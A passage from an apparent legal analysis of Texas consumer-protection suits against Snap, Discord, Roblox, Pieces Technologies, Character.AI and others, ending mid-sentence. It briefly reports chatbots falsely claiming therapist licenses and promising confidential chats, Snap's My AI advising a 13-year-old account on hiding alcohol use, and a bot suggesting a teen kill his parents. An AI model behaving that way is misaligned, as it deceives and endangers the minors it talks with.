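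Roblox said it was disappointed that Paxton had sued rather than work with it, and that the suit relied on "misrepresentations and sensationalized claims". It also said its policies were "purposefully stricter than those found on many other platforms". That claim is riskier to make while defending a deception case than calling the platform "safe", because it is more specific and anyone can compare Roblox's policies with those of its competitors.

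### Snap's answers to the app stores

In its petition against Snap, filed on February 11, 2026, Texas identified statements that were easier to test. Snap owns Snapchat, an app for sending photos, videos and messages that usually disappear after the recipient sees them. To offer an app in Apple's App Store, a company must fill in a questionnaire about the app's content, choosing "none", "infrequent/mild" or "frequent/intense" for each of several categories. Apple uses the answers to set an age rating, and shows both the answers and the rating to anyone who looks up the app.

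According to the Texas Attorney General, Snap told Apple that its app's profanity, sexual content, references to alcohol, tobacco and drugs, and mature or suggestive themes were "infrequent/mild". Those answers produced a "12+" rating, and Snap never chose the higher "17+" rating, though it could have. After Apple revised its ratings, Snap advertised the app as "13+" when 16+ and 18+ were available. Snap's answers in the Google and Microsoft stores led to a rating of "T" for "Teen".

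For a deception case, these statements are more useful than a slogan. Snap chose them from a short menu, knowing that parents would see them, and they appear when a parent is deciding whether to allow the download. Each also makes a claim about the app's content that an investigator can check.

An investigator for the attorney general's office used a new iPhone to set up an account with a 13-year-old's birth date and recorded what the app showed. The content included heavy swearing, a woman repeatedly exposing most of her breasts, a singer describing drug use in a motel room, and a video with the words "I wanna die".

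This proves that such material could reach a 13-year-old's account, but it is weaker evidence of how common the material was. In the public version of the petition, which has many redactions, Texas does not say how long the investigator watched or what share of the videos fell into each category. Some of the examples are also mild, such as a row of glasses on a bar and, listed under mature themes, a profane monologue about having ADHD.

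The wording of the rating is also open to dispute. Apple's description of a 12+ app refers to "infrequent or mild" mature themes. Snap could argue that its answers are accurate if the material is either rare or mild, so a few intense videos among millions would not make them false. Texas alleged that the content was neither. It also quoted Apple's guidance that an app with user-made content should take the age rating of its highest-rated content. Under that standard, a small amount of adult material might be enough to require a higher rating, but the guidance is addressed to developers, and parents looking at the store page see only the answers and the age.

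Texas also used Snap's own figures. In the first half of 2025, the company received 307,660 reports about self-harm and suicide and acted on 0.2% of them, or roughly 600. Its own systems detected 289 instances worldwide. Texas treats these numbers as evidence of neglect, but they would support the answer "infrequent" if Snap's reviewers were right to dismiss the other reports. Someone would have to examine a sample of the dismissed reports to find out.

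The state then turned from content to features, arguing that they also made the age ratings deceptive:

- My AI, a chatbot that Snap opened to all users in April 2023, gave advice to a Washington Post columnist who was testing it with a 13-year-old's account. It explained how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana and discussed a first sexual experience with a 31-year-old partner.
- Find Friends suggests other users to add, and Texas alleged that it had connected minors with adults who went on to groom or assault them, or sell them drugs.
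- Snap Map can show a user's location in real time.
- Disappearing messages encourage teenagers to send sexual images, according to the state, and deprive the police of evidence afterward.

These features may be the most serious dangers in the petition, but they fit the ratings claim less well than the videos do. The four answers that Texas attacked describe content, not whom a child might meet or whether others can find the child on a map. Snap could accept everything Texas says about Snap Map and still maintain that its answer about profanity was correct.

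Texas has a better basis where Snap made a specific statement about the feature. In 2022 the company said it was "impossible to add users under 18" unless the two people had a certain number of friends in common. The state replied that predatory adults can still find minors. That may be true without contradicting Snap, because an adult could find an account without being able to add it. Snap also told parents that their children could share their location with friends "but never with strangers". On Snapchat, "friends" means anyone the user has accepted, including people the user has never met, and Texas argued that parents would not understand the word that way.

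### The DTPA and the SCOPE Act together

The Snap petition has nine counts under the DTPA and three under the SCOPE Act. The DTPA counts overlap heavily. Texas devoted one to each of the four content answers, one to the Apple rating, one to the Teen rating, and one to the claim that all of these were misleading together. The eighth count alleges, on the same facts, that Snap failed to disclose how much adult content the app contained, and the ninth concerns addiction.

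The three SCOPE Act counts against Snap closely follow those in the first TikTok suit. Texas drew most of the facts from Snap's public support pages. There, Snap says it collects names, dates of birth, contacts and much else, and shares information with advertisers and other partners. It also describes its parental controls, called Family Center. To use them, a parent must open a Snapchat account and invite the child, who can refuse.

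Texas alleged that Snap asks for no information about the supposed parent's identity. The state argued that even if Snap did verify parents, its method would not be commercially reasonable, because the child decides whether the parent gets access. Texas also complained that Snap's Family Center doesn't let parents control most of the child's privacy settings, including whether Snap shares the child's data.

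In the most ambitious part of its data count, Texas alleged that Snap discloses minors' information to other Snapchat users as well as to advertisers. When someone searches for a minor's private account, Snap displays the name and username, which the state treated as an unlawful disclosure. If a court agrees, a social network would need a verified parent's permission before including a known minor in its search results. Snap can argue that the Legislature had commercial data transfers in mind, but the words "share" and "disclose" are broad enough for the state's reading.

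Texas was more cautious elsewhere, leaving out sections of the SCOPE Act that a federal court had blocked. It also brought no count over purchases, even though the Act bars known minors from making them without a parent's permission and the petition describes how users can pay to restore account features.

The SCOPE Act and the DTPA each make up for a weakness in the other. Texas alleged that the birthday field on Snapchat's sign-up screen starts at a date 18 years in the past, so a child in a hurry can register as an adult. This allegation helps little under the SCOPE Act, which mainly protects users who register as minors. It matters under the DTPA because Snap was telling parents about protections for teenagers that would not apply to such a child. The SCOPE Act counts, in turn, do not require Texas to prove that anyone said anything false.

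Texas also sought different court orders under the two laws. Under the DTPA, it asked the court to stop Snap from describing its mature content as "infrequent/mild", presenting the app as safe for minors, advertising the 12+, 13+ and Teen ratings, and failing to disclose the adult content. Snap could comply with much of that by choosing a higher rating and adding a warning. Under the SCOPE Act, Texas asked the court to order Snap to obey the sections at issue, which would require Snap to change the product. It would have to verify parents, give them control of their children's settings, and stop sharing known minors' data until a parent allowed it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Paxton wanted a ban on advertising Snapchat to children, but the orders listed in the petition do not include one.

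Texas describes Snap's Family Center differently in the two parts of its case, which creates a small problem for the state. When it argues that Snap exaggerated the tool's usefulness, it says the controls are largely limited to showing parents who their child's friends are and whom the child has been messaging. In its SCOPE Act argument, it acknowledges that parents can also monitor location and usage and limit sensitive content. Snap's lawyers will probably quote the second description to rebut the first. None of the nine DTPA counts is specifically about Family Center, so a jury would consider Snap's statements about it only as part of the more general claims about safety.

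### Addictive design as a hidden danger

In its last DTPA count against Snap, Texas alleged that the company designed the app to be addictive, knew that it harmed children's mental health, and did not tell children or their parents. This count does not depend on the age ratings.

According to the petition, an endless feed and autoplay remove natural stopping points, notifications call users back at all hours, and disappearing messages give them a reason to return before they miss something. A "Snapstreak" counts how many days in a row two people have exchanged photos or videos. Texas alleged that teenagers treat the number as a measure of friendship and feel pressure to keep the streak going. Snap warns them when a streak is about to end and, if they lose it, offers to restore it for a fee.

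Subscribers to the paid version, Snapchat+, could also see where they ranked among a friend's eight closest contacts, with a planet representing each rank. After public criticism, Snap turned the feature off by default but kept it available to subscribers.

Because the DTPA does not ban addictive design, Texas relied on subdivision 24, the provision on withheld information. The state has to show that Snap knew the app was addictive, withheld that information to get people to use it, and would have lost those users if it had told them. Lawsuits by families and school districts over similar features focus on the design itself. Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* describes a trial of Meta and Google over whether they deliberately designed their platforms to hook children.

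Under subdivision 24, Texas does not have to prove that Snapchat made any particular child ill, but it must still establish that there was something to disclose. Much of the research described in the petition concerns social media in general. The petition says that heavy users are more likely to be depressed, which could be because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. It also says that teenagers who cut back in experiments became less anxious and depressed, which is better evidence of cause but does not show what Snapchat in particular does. Texas relied too on a 2023 advisory from the US Surgeon General, which said that features like these lead to excessive use. The advisory gives the claim authority, but because it was public, Snap can argue that it did not conceal the danger.

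Evidence of what Snap knew could therefore decide this count. Texas cites internal documents on the endless feed and Snapstreaks, but nearly all of their contents are redacted in the public petition. The best public evidence so far is the fee for restoring a streak. It suggests that Snap understood how strongly users felt about losing one, although a company can know that people value a feature without believing that it harms them. The fee may also help Texas answer the objection that the DTPA does not cover free services, at least for users who paid it.

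Snap advertised Snapchat with the slogan "Less social media. More Snapchat", and one of its vice presidents told a Senate subcommittee in 2021 that the app "was built as an antidote to social media". A parent might reasonably take these statements as a promise that Snapchat avoids the practices of other platforms. Yet Texas based its addiction count only on what Snap failed to disclose. The specific orders it requested don't match that claim, because they would forbid misleading statements about addictiveness but require a disclosure only about adult content. If Texas wants a warning label on the app, it will have to rely on its more general request for an injunction against the conduct it described.

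Texas also did not ask the court to make Snap remove the endless feed or Snapstreaks. Under a deception theory, Snap could keep these features if it disclosed the danger.

### Discord's default settings

In its May 22, 2026 suit against Discord, Texas focused more on how the service operates. Discord lets people talk by text, voice and video, often in groups of strangers with a shared interest. Texas accused the company of failing to warn users about grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse the child. According to Bloomberg Law's *Restraining Order Against Discord in Safety Case Lifted for Now* (2026), the state asked for $10,000 per violation of the DTPA and an order requiring Discord to set its default safety settings to the maximum.

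Default settings help the state's case because the company chooses them. A stranger who messages a child is responsible for the message, but Discord decided whether new accounts would accept messages from strangers. A default can also support a deception claim if the company advertises protections that users have to find and turn on. But a weak default is not itself a false statement, so Texas still needs to identify something that Discord said or failed to say.

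Texas also asked the court to make Discord verify every user's age. State AG Report's *AG Paxton Secures Court Order on Discord Child Protection Measures* says that anyone in Texas could open an account with an email address and a self-reported birthday. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes the request as made under the SCOPE Act, but the counts in the petition do not allege violations of that Act. The Act would not have easily supported the order anyway, because it requires most services only to register users' ages. Texas sought the order under a general deception law, asking the court to impose a requirement that the Legislature had not imposed on most platforms.

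Texas's best argument against Discord was that the company already gave users in the United Kingdom age checks and safer default settings, so it could hardly call such measures impractical. The comparison does not prove that Discord misled anyone in Texas, but it may have had some effect. After the court lifted an early restraining order, Discord agreed to a temporary injunction extending the British protections to Texas children.

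The state sought the return of revenue as well as penalties. The DTPA provides for restoring what a company took from people. That provision is a better fit for a subscriber who paid for a service the company had misdescribed than for a child who paid nothing or for revenue that came from other businesses.

A Discord spokesperson said that the suit "does not reflect the platform we have built" or the company's investment in safety, and that Discord looked forward to working with policymakers. Like Roblox, Discord cited its safety work in general. Showing exactly what it told parents about strangers and default settings would be a stronger answer in court.

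### Elements of the five petitions

In the table, a dash means that the sources discussed above do not report the element as part of that case.

| Petition | Safety claims | Failure to warn | Addictive design | Age checks | Parental tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, October 2024 | No | No | No | Verification of parents only | Yes |
| TikTok, January 2025 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Roblox, November 2025 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
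| Snap, February 2026 | Yes, mainly age ratings | Yes: adult content and addiction | Yes, as an omission | Sign-up screen criticized; parents' verification pleaded | Yes |
| Discord, May 2026 | – | Yes: grooming | – | Yes, for all users | – |

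## How Texas investigated AI products before OpenAI

When Paxton's office began investigating AI products in 2024, it examined advertising claims, privacy promises and data practices, as it had in its other technology cases. It took this approach even though a company has a much more direct role in its chatbot's replies, which come from a model it built or chose to run, than in messages between users. Most of the messages that put children at risk on Snapchat and Discord come from other people. The first company to settle sold software to hospitals.

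### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes generative AI that drafts patient summaries and progress notes inside a hospital's electronic health record. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time so its software could summarize each patient's condition and treatment for staff, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement*, 2024).

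Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In a hospital summary, a hallucination could be a diagnosis the patient never received. Pieces told hospitals that serious hallucinations were extremely rare. According to Healthcare Dive, it claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" hallucinations under one in 100,000.

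The two rates are equal, since 0.001% is one in 100,000. If the rates are per summary, a hospital could expect fewer than one severe and fewer than one critical hallucination in every 100,000 summaries. Pieces had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. In 5.4 million summaries, the advertised rates would allow fewer than 54 errors of each kind, or fewer than 108 in all if no error counts as both.

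But the state quoted the severe error rate without a unit. If the rate counts factual statements and an average summary contains 20 of them, then 100,000 summaries contain two million statements, and almost 20 of those could be severe errors without making the advertised rate false. A hospital would also need to know how Pieces defined "severe" and "critical", because a narrow definition lowers the rate without making the product more accurate.

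The result also depends on how Pieces looked for errors. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that its system picks summaries at random and that a second, adversarial AI compares them with the medical records. If the second AI flags a possible severe hallucination, a physician reviews the summary and corrects it. The physician sees only what the second AI flags, so if that AI missed half of the severe errors, the true rate would be at least double the measured one.

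Even if its review method were perfect and found no severe errors, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

The spokesperson said the state's investigation consisted of an interview and "extensive" written documentation of the classification system, the metrics and the calculations behind them. The attorney general's office concluded that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. In its announcement, the office did not give its own error rate or explain where Pieces had gone wrong, so an outsider cannot tell whether it objected to the definitions, the sampling or the count.

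The office announced the settlement on September 18, 2024, in the form of an assurance of voluntary compliance. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces must:

- disclose how it defines and calculates its accuracy metrics, if it uses them in advertising or marketing;
- tell current and future customers about any known uses of its products that are harmful or could be;
- inform its directors and employees of the terms, and submit to monitoring of its compliance.

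The assurance lasts five years, though Pieces may ask the state to rescind it after one year. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that a five-year end date was "not the norm". The company paid nothing, although The National Law Review noted that the DTPA allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court had counted one violation for each of the four hospitals, the maximum would have been $40,000, but the state could have argued for counting each advertisement or sale.

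Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its hallucination rate was accurate. It called the press release "wholly inconsistent with" the assurance, which it said dealt only with the hallucination rate, did not mention the safety of its products and offered no evidence of a risk to the public interest. In one sentence of the release, the office said it had found that Pieces made deceptive claims, but in another only that the metrics were "likely" inaccurate. A company in the same position could try to negotiate the wording of the announcement along with the terms.

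Pieces's claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 was a good target for Texas because it is either true or false once the terms are defined, whereas Roblox can argue about what parents understand by "safe". Texas needed records that only Pieces had to test the claim, and it obtained them before filing anything. The office later preferred to sue first, but that would have made little sense here, because without the records it could hardly have said why the figure was wrong.

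The settlement corrected Pieces' advertising more than its product. The company can keep selling the same software with the same error rate if it explains how it calculated any figure it advertises. Hospitals can use that information better than most customers could, because they employ people who understand clinical risk and can check summaries against their own records. A similar disclosure would help a teenager using a chatbot much less.

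### The December 2024 inquiry into 15 companies

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and publish them for others to talk to. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021. In December 2024, two Texas families sued the company and Google, its financial backer, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused their school-aged children and encouraged self-harm and violence, according to Futurism. The Record's *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies* reported that one chatbot had suggested that a teenager kill his parents.

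Days later, on December 12, Paxton announced investigations of Character.AI and 14 other companies. He named only three of the others: Reddit, Instagram and Discord. WIRED later identified Rumble, Quora and WeChat as targets too. Character.AI is the only one of these seven known mainly for an AI chatbot. The rest are social networks, messaging services and sites where people post videos or answers.

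The families had complained about what the chatbots wrote, but the state demanded that the companies explain how they collected and used the data of people under 18, according to WIRED. The Texas Attorney General's Office based the inquiry on the SCOPE Act's rules about parental permission and parental tools, and on the TDPSA's notice and consent requirements.

At the time, the office had few laws that fit the families' complaints better than the data rules did. A federal court had blocked the SCOPE Act's requirement to keep harmful content from minors. TRAIGA, which bans AI intended to encourage self-harm, would not take effect for more than a year. Under the DTPA, the state would have had to show a deceptive act, and a cruel or dangerous reply is not necessarily deceptive. The data rules at least gave the office a reason to demand records from the company.

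The office said in its announcement that the protections of both laws "extend to how minors interact with AI products", a legal position that had not been settled. The SCOPE Act applies only to services on which users can interact socially. It is easier to argue that the act covers Character.AI, where people publish characters for one another, than a chatbot that people use alone.

The office also described the TDPSA more broadly than the statute is written. It referred to companies that collect "minors'" data, but the act's special rule for children covers only children aged 12 and under. For a teenager, the state would have to show that the company processed sensitive data, such as a health diagnosis, without consent. If a 15-year-old told a chatbot about feeling suicidal, a court might not regard that as a diagnosis.

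Few public results have followed the 2024 demands. Texas sued Discord about 17 months later, but over predators and the company's safety claims, as The Texas Tribune reported, rather than children's data. Meta, which owns Instagram, settled a child-safety case with Texas in August 2026. It is unclear whether the 2024 demands contributed to that case.

Texas apparently never sued Character.AI. Kentucky was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), and no later Texas suit against the company is known. The absence of a suit does not mean that the office cleared the company, since it could have resolved the matter privately under the TDPSA's cure period or kept the inquiry open without further action.

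### Chatbots that claimed to be therapists

On August 18, 2025, the office opened a second inquiry into Character.AI, this time focused on deception, and included Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for making custom chatbots. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2025) says the office issued civil investigative demands to find out whether the companies had broken laws against fraudulent claims, privacy misrepresentations and the concealment of material data uses. The office did not publish a list of the documents it wanted.

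The office alleged that chatbots impersonated licensed mental health professionals and invented qualifications. According to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025), characters with names like "psychologist" or "therapist" may have led children to believe that they were receiving legitimate mental health support. The office also said that chatbots claimed conversations were private, while the terms of service showed that the companies logged and tracked conversations and used them for targeted advertising and to develop their algorithms.

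Both companies pointed to disclaimers. A Meta spokesperson told Texas Scorecard that the company tells users that AI generates the answers, that its AIs "aren't licensed professionals", and that it designed its models to direct users to qualified help when appropriate. Character.AI said that every chat carries a notice that the characters are fictional. It adds a warning not to rely on characters for professional advice if their names include words such as "therapist" or "doctor".

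These replies answer one version of the credentials claim fairly well. Paxton had accused the companies of "misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools", but Engadget's *Texas AG to investigate Meta and Character.AI over 'misleading' mental health claims* reports that neither company says people should use its chatbots that way. If Texas had to find a false statement in the companies' own marketing, it might have found little.

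The state's better argument relies on the chatbots' replies. Engadget notes that Character.AI hosted several "Therapist" and "Psychologist" characters, and that both companies' chatbots had claimed to be licensed. Users see a notice at the edge of the screen that the character is fictional, but a reply can contradict the notice, and a distressed teenager may believe the reply. Texas could argue that the overall impression was false, as it did when it accused Google of hiding the truth in a second settings page.

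To make that argument under the DTPA, Texas would have to show that the company was responsible for the reply. Google wrote its own statement about Location History, whereas on Character.AI a user chose the name "psychologist" and described the character, and the company's model then composed the claim to hold a license. The company could blame the user or say that no employee approved the words. The state could answer that the company operates the model, earns money from the conversations and knew what such characters tended to claim. Section 230 may also matter, because the company could treat the user's description as content supplied by someone else.

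Texas could also plead an omission. If Character.AI knew that its therapist characters regularly invented licenses but did not tell users or parents, the state could rely on the DTPA's provision about withheld information. It would need proof of what the company knew, the kind of evidence an investigative demand can produce.

The disclaimers are a weaker defense on confidentiality, because a person can understand that a "therapist" is software and still believe that nobody else will read the conversation. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested one such character. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) quotes its assurance that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", taking the quotation from a court filing by other states. Jones adds that, according to Character.AI's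 own documentation, the company trains its models on users' interactions.

On those facts, the chatbot's promise was false for anyone whose conversations the company kept or used. The company's best defense would be that its terms and privacy policy were accurate. That defense might succeed if the user was an adult who had agreed to the terms, but a jury might doubt that a child had read them or would believe them over a direct promise in the chat.

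The office did not announce a suit or settlement in this inquiry either. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. By then, the company was facing private lawsuits and investigations by several states, and nothing public shows that the Texas demands caused the change.

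### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of user chats

In October 2026, while the results of both Texas inquiries were still unknown, Character.AI filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganize or sell its business under court supervision. The plan put up for sale the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to registered minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office.

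Those conversations covered subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, Giella reports. The company had linked them to user profiles, internet addresses and, for some flagged users, risk scores. The attorneys general argued that the sale contradicted Character.AI's statements that it would not sell users' personal information, as a lawyer told Giella. In August 2025, Texas had set out to investigate the same kind of conflict between a privacy promise and a data practice.

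Other states had also been investigating Character.AI. Several began after a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, and their investigation found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty attorneys general filed a notice on October 14 asking for protections in any sale. They pointed out that Character.AI had restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse the restrictions.

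A state that already had an assurance or an injunction would have been in a stronger position, because it could have asked the court to hold the buyer to terms the company had accepted. Texas is not known to have had either. A state can generally still enforce its consumer laws against a bankrupt company, but it can collect a money penalty only through the bankruptcy case, where it competes with other creditors for the company's remaining assets.

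At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent official who examines how a sale would affect customers' data. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid of $10 million for the platform and its user data. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company was one day old when it bid and that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The judge accepted the company as lead bidder after its financial backer was identified as the investment firm Octave Advisors.

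The states objected on November 20, saying that the buyer would have no duty to honor people's requests to delete their data. Jones reports that they asked the judge to exclude certain categories of sensitive data from the sale, along with the AI models trained on them. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had required companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022, for instance, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built with information collected from children under 13.

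The auction took place as planned, but on different terms. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a non-exclusive license to some of the technology for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adults' conversations will transfer with the platform. Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, on the grounds that Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the service running. The court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

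Excluding minors' accounts meets the most obvious objection but leaves two gaps. Character.AI can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so if a 14-year-old registered with an adult's birth date, the child's conversations may transfer with the rest. The sale also includes the AI models. Jones points out that deleting a conversation does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it, and that people can sometimes recover personal information from such models.

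Texas had its own legal interest in the original plan. If the SCOPE Act covers Character.AI, selling Texas children's accounts without their parents' permission could have violated a rule in the act. Paxton's office had been investigating compliance with that rule since 2024.

Texas is nevertheless missing from Giella's list of the 41 states that, with the District of Columbia, opposed the sale in November. This is poor evidence that Texas stayed out of the case, because Massachusetts is missing too, although its Attorney General's Office had announced in October that the state was seeking protections in the bankruptcy (*AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A state can also file separately or negotiate with the company directly.

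### Other AI developers, and OpenAI before the suit

Paxton's office also announced an investigation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek under the TDPSA in February 2025, and sent Meta the demand about its AI glasses in May 2026. Klibanoff reported that the office had taken no action against Elon Musk over his company's chatbot, Grok, by the time it sued OpenAI.

It is uncertain whether the office investigated OpenAI before suing it. Klibanoff's article on the suit mentions no earlier inquiry, but the office does not have to announce its demands, and WIRED had to identify some of the targets itself in 2024. The DTPA also does not require a demand before a suit.

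A demand to OpenAI before the suit could have given Texas internal records and sworn answers before it chose its claims, as happened with Pieces. Without one, the state would have had to build its petition from public statements, press reports and other people's lawsuits, then look for internal evidence through discovery. Internal documents quoted in a petition can suggest an earlier demand but do not prove one, since Texas took some of its most useful quotations against Meta from the records of an Illinois case.

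## Choosing the court and the lawyers, and seeking emergency orders

Before filing a lawsuit, the attorney general's office has to choose a county and make sure a Texas court will have power over the company. It also decides whether to seek an emergency order and which lawyers will argue the case. Texas has had problems with each of these steps.

### The county

Section 17.47(b) of the DTPA lets the state sue where the defendant resides, has its principal place of business or "has done business", or where the transaction at issue took place. If both sides consent, the suit can go to Travis County, which includes Austin. The "has done business" ground matters most against an out-of-state technology company. Bracewell and Syed write that the state often alleges this because people in the county can use the company's platform. If that is enough, Texas can sue a popular online service in any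 of its 254 counties.

The Texas attorney general's office has filed in many counties. It sued Google in Victoria and Midland counties, Sony in Nueces County, and Snap, Discord and OpenAI in Collin County, north of Dallas. It sued Roblox in King County, which has about 265 residents. A district court jury has 12 members, so a trial there would need about one in every 22 residents, including children.

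Bracewell and Syed think the office avoids Houston, Dallas, San Antonio and Austin because its accounts of corporate wrongdoing are likely to appeal to juries elsewhere. They cite no verdicts, and few exist because these cases usually settle. The office's choice of counties is also less consistent than the King County filing suggests. Collin County has more than a million people, and the office sued Epic Systems and the television maker LG in Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth.

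A company can contest the state's choice of court, as TikTok did. Texas filed both of its TikTok suits in Galveston County, and the company asked the court to move them to Travis County. It argued that the mere presence of Galveston users on a "generally available online platform" did not satisfy the DTPA. The court transferred the first suit on March 19, 2025, more than five months after Texas filed it. The court then combined the two cases at the state's request, but later reversed that decision. It transferred the second suit on April 10, by an order both sides had agreed to.

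Those orders do not bind judges in other counties, but Roblox or any other company whose service is available everywhere can make the same argument. The state would have a better answer if it could point to a paying subscriber, a purchase or an injured user in the county.

The county where Texas sued also used to determine which court heard the appeal. When Google appealed from Victoria County in 2023, the case went to the Thirteenth Court of Appeals, which covers that part of the state. In September 2024, the Legislature's new Fifteenth Court of Appeals opened to hear most civil appeals involving the state, from every county. The two courts have since reached very different conclusions about when Texas can sue an out-of-state company over what it says online.

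### Google's successful appeal

An out-of-state company disputes a Texas court's power over it by filing a special appearance. It must do so before or with any other response to the suit, or it loses the objection. Google filed one in the case over location tracking and private browsing. The Victoria County District Court rejected it in its *Order Denying Google's Verified Amended Special Appearance* (2023), and Google appealed without waiting for a trial.

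A court can have two kinds of power over a company. General jurisdiction allows people to sue a company over anything it does anywhere, but only in a state where it is "at home", which normally means where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. Specific jurisdiction covers only lawsuits that have a substantial connection to business the company has deliberately done in the state.

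Texas argued that Google was subject to both. For general jurisdiction, it cited about 5,500 Google workers in Texas, including temporary staff and contractors, and one of the company's four data centers. Texas also accounted for about 8.9% of Google's US revenue. Chief Justice Tijerina (2025), in *Google LLC v. The State of Texas*, compared those figures with Google's business nationwide and worldwide and held that they did not make Texas Google's home. This was the easier of the two questions, since few companies are at home in more than two states.

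The ruling on specific jurisdiction hurt the state much more. Google did business in Texas, so the appeal depended on whether that business was connected with the alleged deception. Tijerina reasoned that the main complaint was about misleading terms and disclosures, that Google employees outside Texas had produced them, and that most of the evidence would therefore concern events elsewhere. The state had not alleged that anyone in Google's Texas offices made the statements, and employees directing them at Texans "from afar" did not give a Texas court jurisdiction over the company. The appeals court dismissed the case on January 9, 2025, three years after Texas sued.

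Tijerina also distinguished a 2021 US Supreme Court decision, *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court*, which held that a carmaker that served a state's market could be sued there over a car that injured someone in the state. Texas, by contrast, had not alleged that Google's product itself caused an injury.

This reasoning would make the DTPA hard to enforce against most large technology companies, which write their policies and settings pages at headquarters. The Texas Attorney General's *Petition for Review* (2025) made this objection. Texas argued that Google delivered its statements to Texans in Texas, wherever it drafted them, and that the data collection that made the statements false also happened there, on phones Google knew to be in the state. Texas relied on a 2023 Texas Supreme Court decision that Volkswagen could be sued in Texas over software it had developed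 abroad and installed in cars in Texas.

In the petition, Texas also objected that the appeals court had considered only what the state alleged when it sued, even though the state had answered Google's special appearance with a declaration and nearly 60 exhibits. Texas courts of appeals disagree about whether a court should consider only those initial allegations.

The Texas Supreme Court never resolved either point. The two sides told the court in April that they were in productive settlement talks, Legal Newsline reported, and announced a deal in May. The Supreme Court of Texas's *Orders Pronounced October 24, 2025* (2025) then vacated the appeals court's judgment "without hearing oral argument or considering the merits". Under the procedural rule the court applied, vacating a judgment does not withdraw the opinion unless the court specifically orders that. A defendant can therefore still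 quote Tijerina's reasoning, even though the judgment it supported has been vacated.

### The Yelp ruling and LG's objection

Eight days before the Texas Supreme Court issued that order, the Fifteenth Court ruled for the state in a similar case. In 2022 the review site Yelp had put notices on the pages of crisis pregnancy centers across the country, warning that the centers might offer limited medical services. Texas sued under the DTPA in Bastrop County, and the trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. While the state's appeal was pending, Yelp's *Third Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) cited the Google decision to the Fifteenth Court. Yelp's employees had written the notices in California, and the company argued that its case was even stronger than Google's.

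The Fifteenth Court disagreed. The Texas Civil Justice League, a business group that follows such cases, summarizes its reasons. Yelp had remote employees in Texas, sold advertising aimed at Texans in particular places, and used Texas location data to identify the centers. Running a website that Texans could see would not have been enough alone, but these contacts were, and they were connected to the notices. It made no difference that Yelp had done the same in every other state. Bloomberg Law's *Yelp Must Face Texas Suit Over Pregnancy Center Disclaimers* (2025) reported that Justice April Farris wrote that a contrary rule would encourage companies "to commit harms everywhere" to avoid being sued anywhere.

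NetChoice's *Amicus Brief*, filed for the technology industry, warned that the ruling would let people sue any website anywhere in the country. That overstates the decision, which relied on Yelp's employees, advertising and use of data as well as on what Texans saw. MediaPost's *Texas Battles Yelp Over 'Crisis Pregnancy Center' Warnings* reports that Paxton's office defended the ruling by arguing that it depended on the specific facts of the case. In September 2026 the Texas Supreme Court declined, without giving a reason, to review the decision, according to MediaPost's *Yelp Must Face Texas Suit Over 'Crisis Pregnancy Center' Warnings* (2026). This leaves the state with a favorable ruling from the court that now hears most of its appeals, though declining review does not mean the Supreme Court endorsed the decision.

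The objection can still help defendants. LG, one of five television makers that Texas sued in December 2025, filed a special appearance arguing that the state had shown no misstatement specific to Texas. After a hearing but before any ruling, the attorney general's office dismissed the suit on December 23 "without prejudice", meaning that it could sue again. The state may have wanted to avoid a second adverse decision like the one in Google's case, or may have preferred to negotiate.

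Texas also lost part of the Yelp appeal because of what it had left out of its petition. It argued that Yelp had accepted general jurisdiction by registering to do business in the state, but it raised the theory only after Yelp objected, and the Fifteenth Court refused to consider it. Gabriel Segovia, a lawyer at Adams & Reese, advises plaintiffs to plead every basis for jurisdiction at the outset. After Google, Yelp and TikTok, a careful petition would allege:

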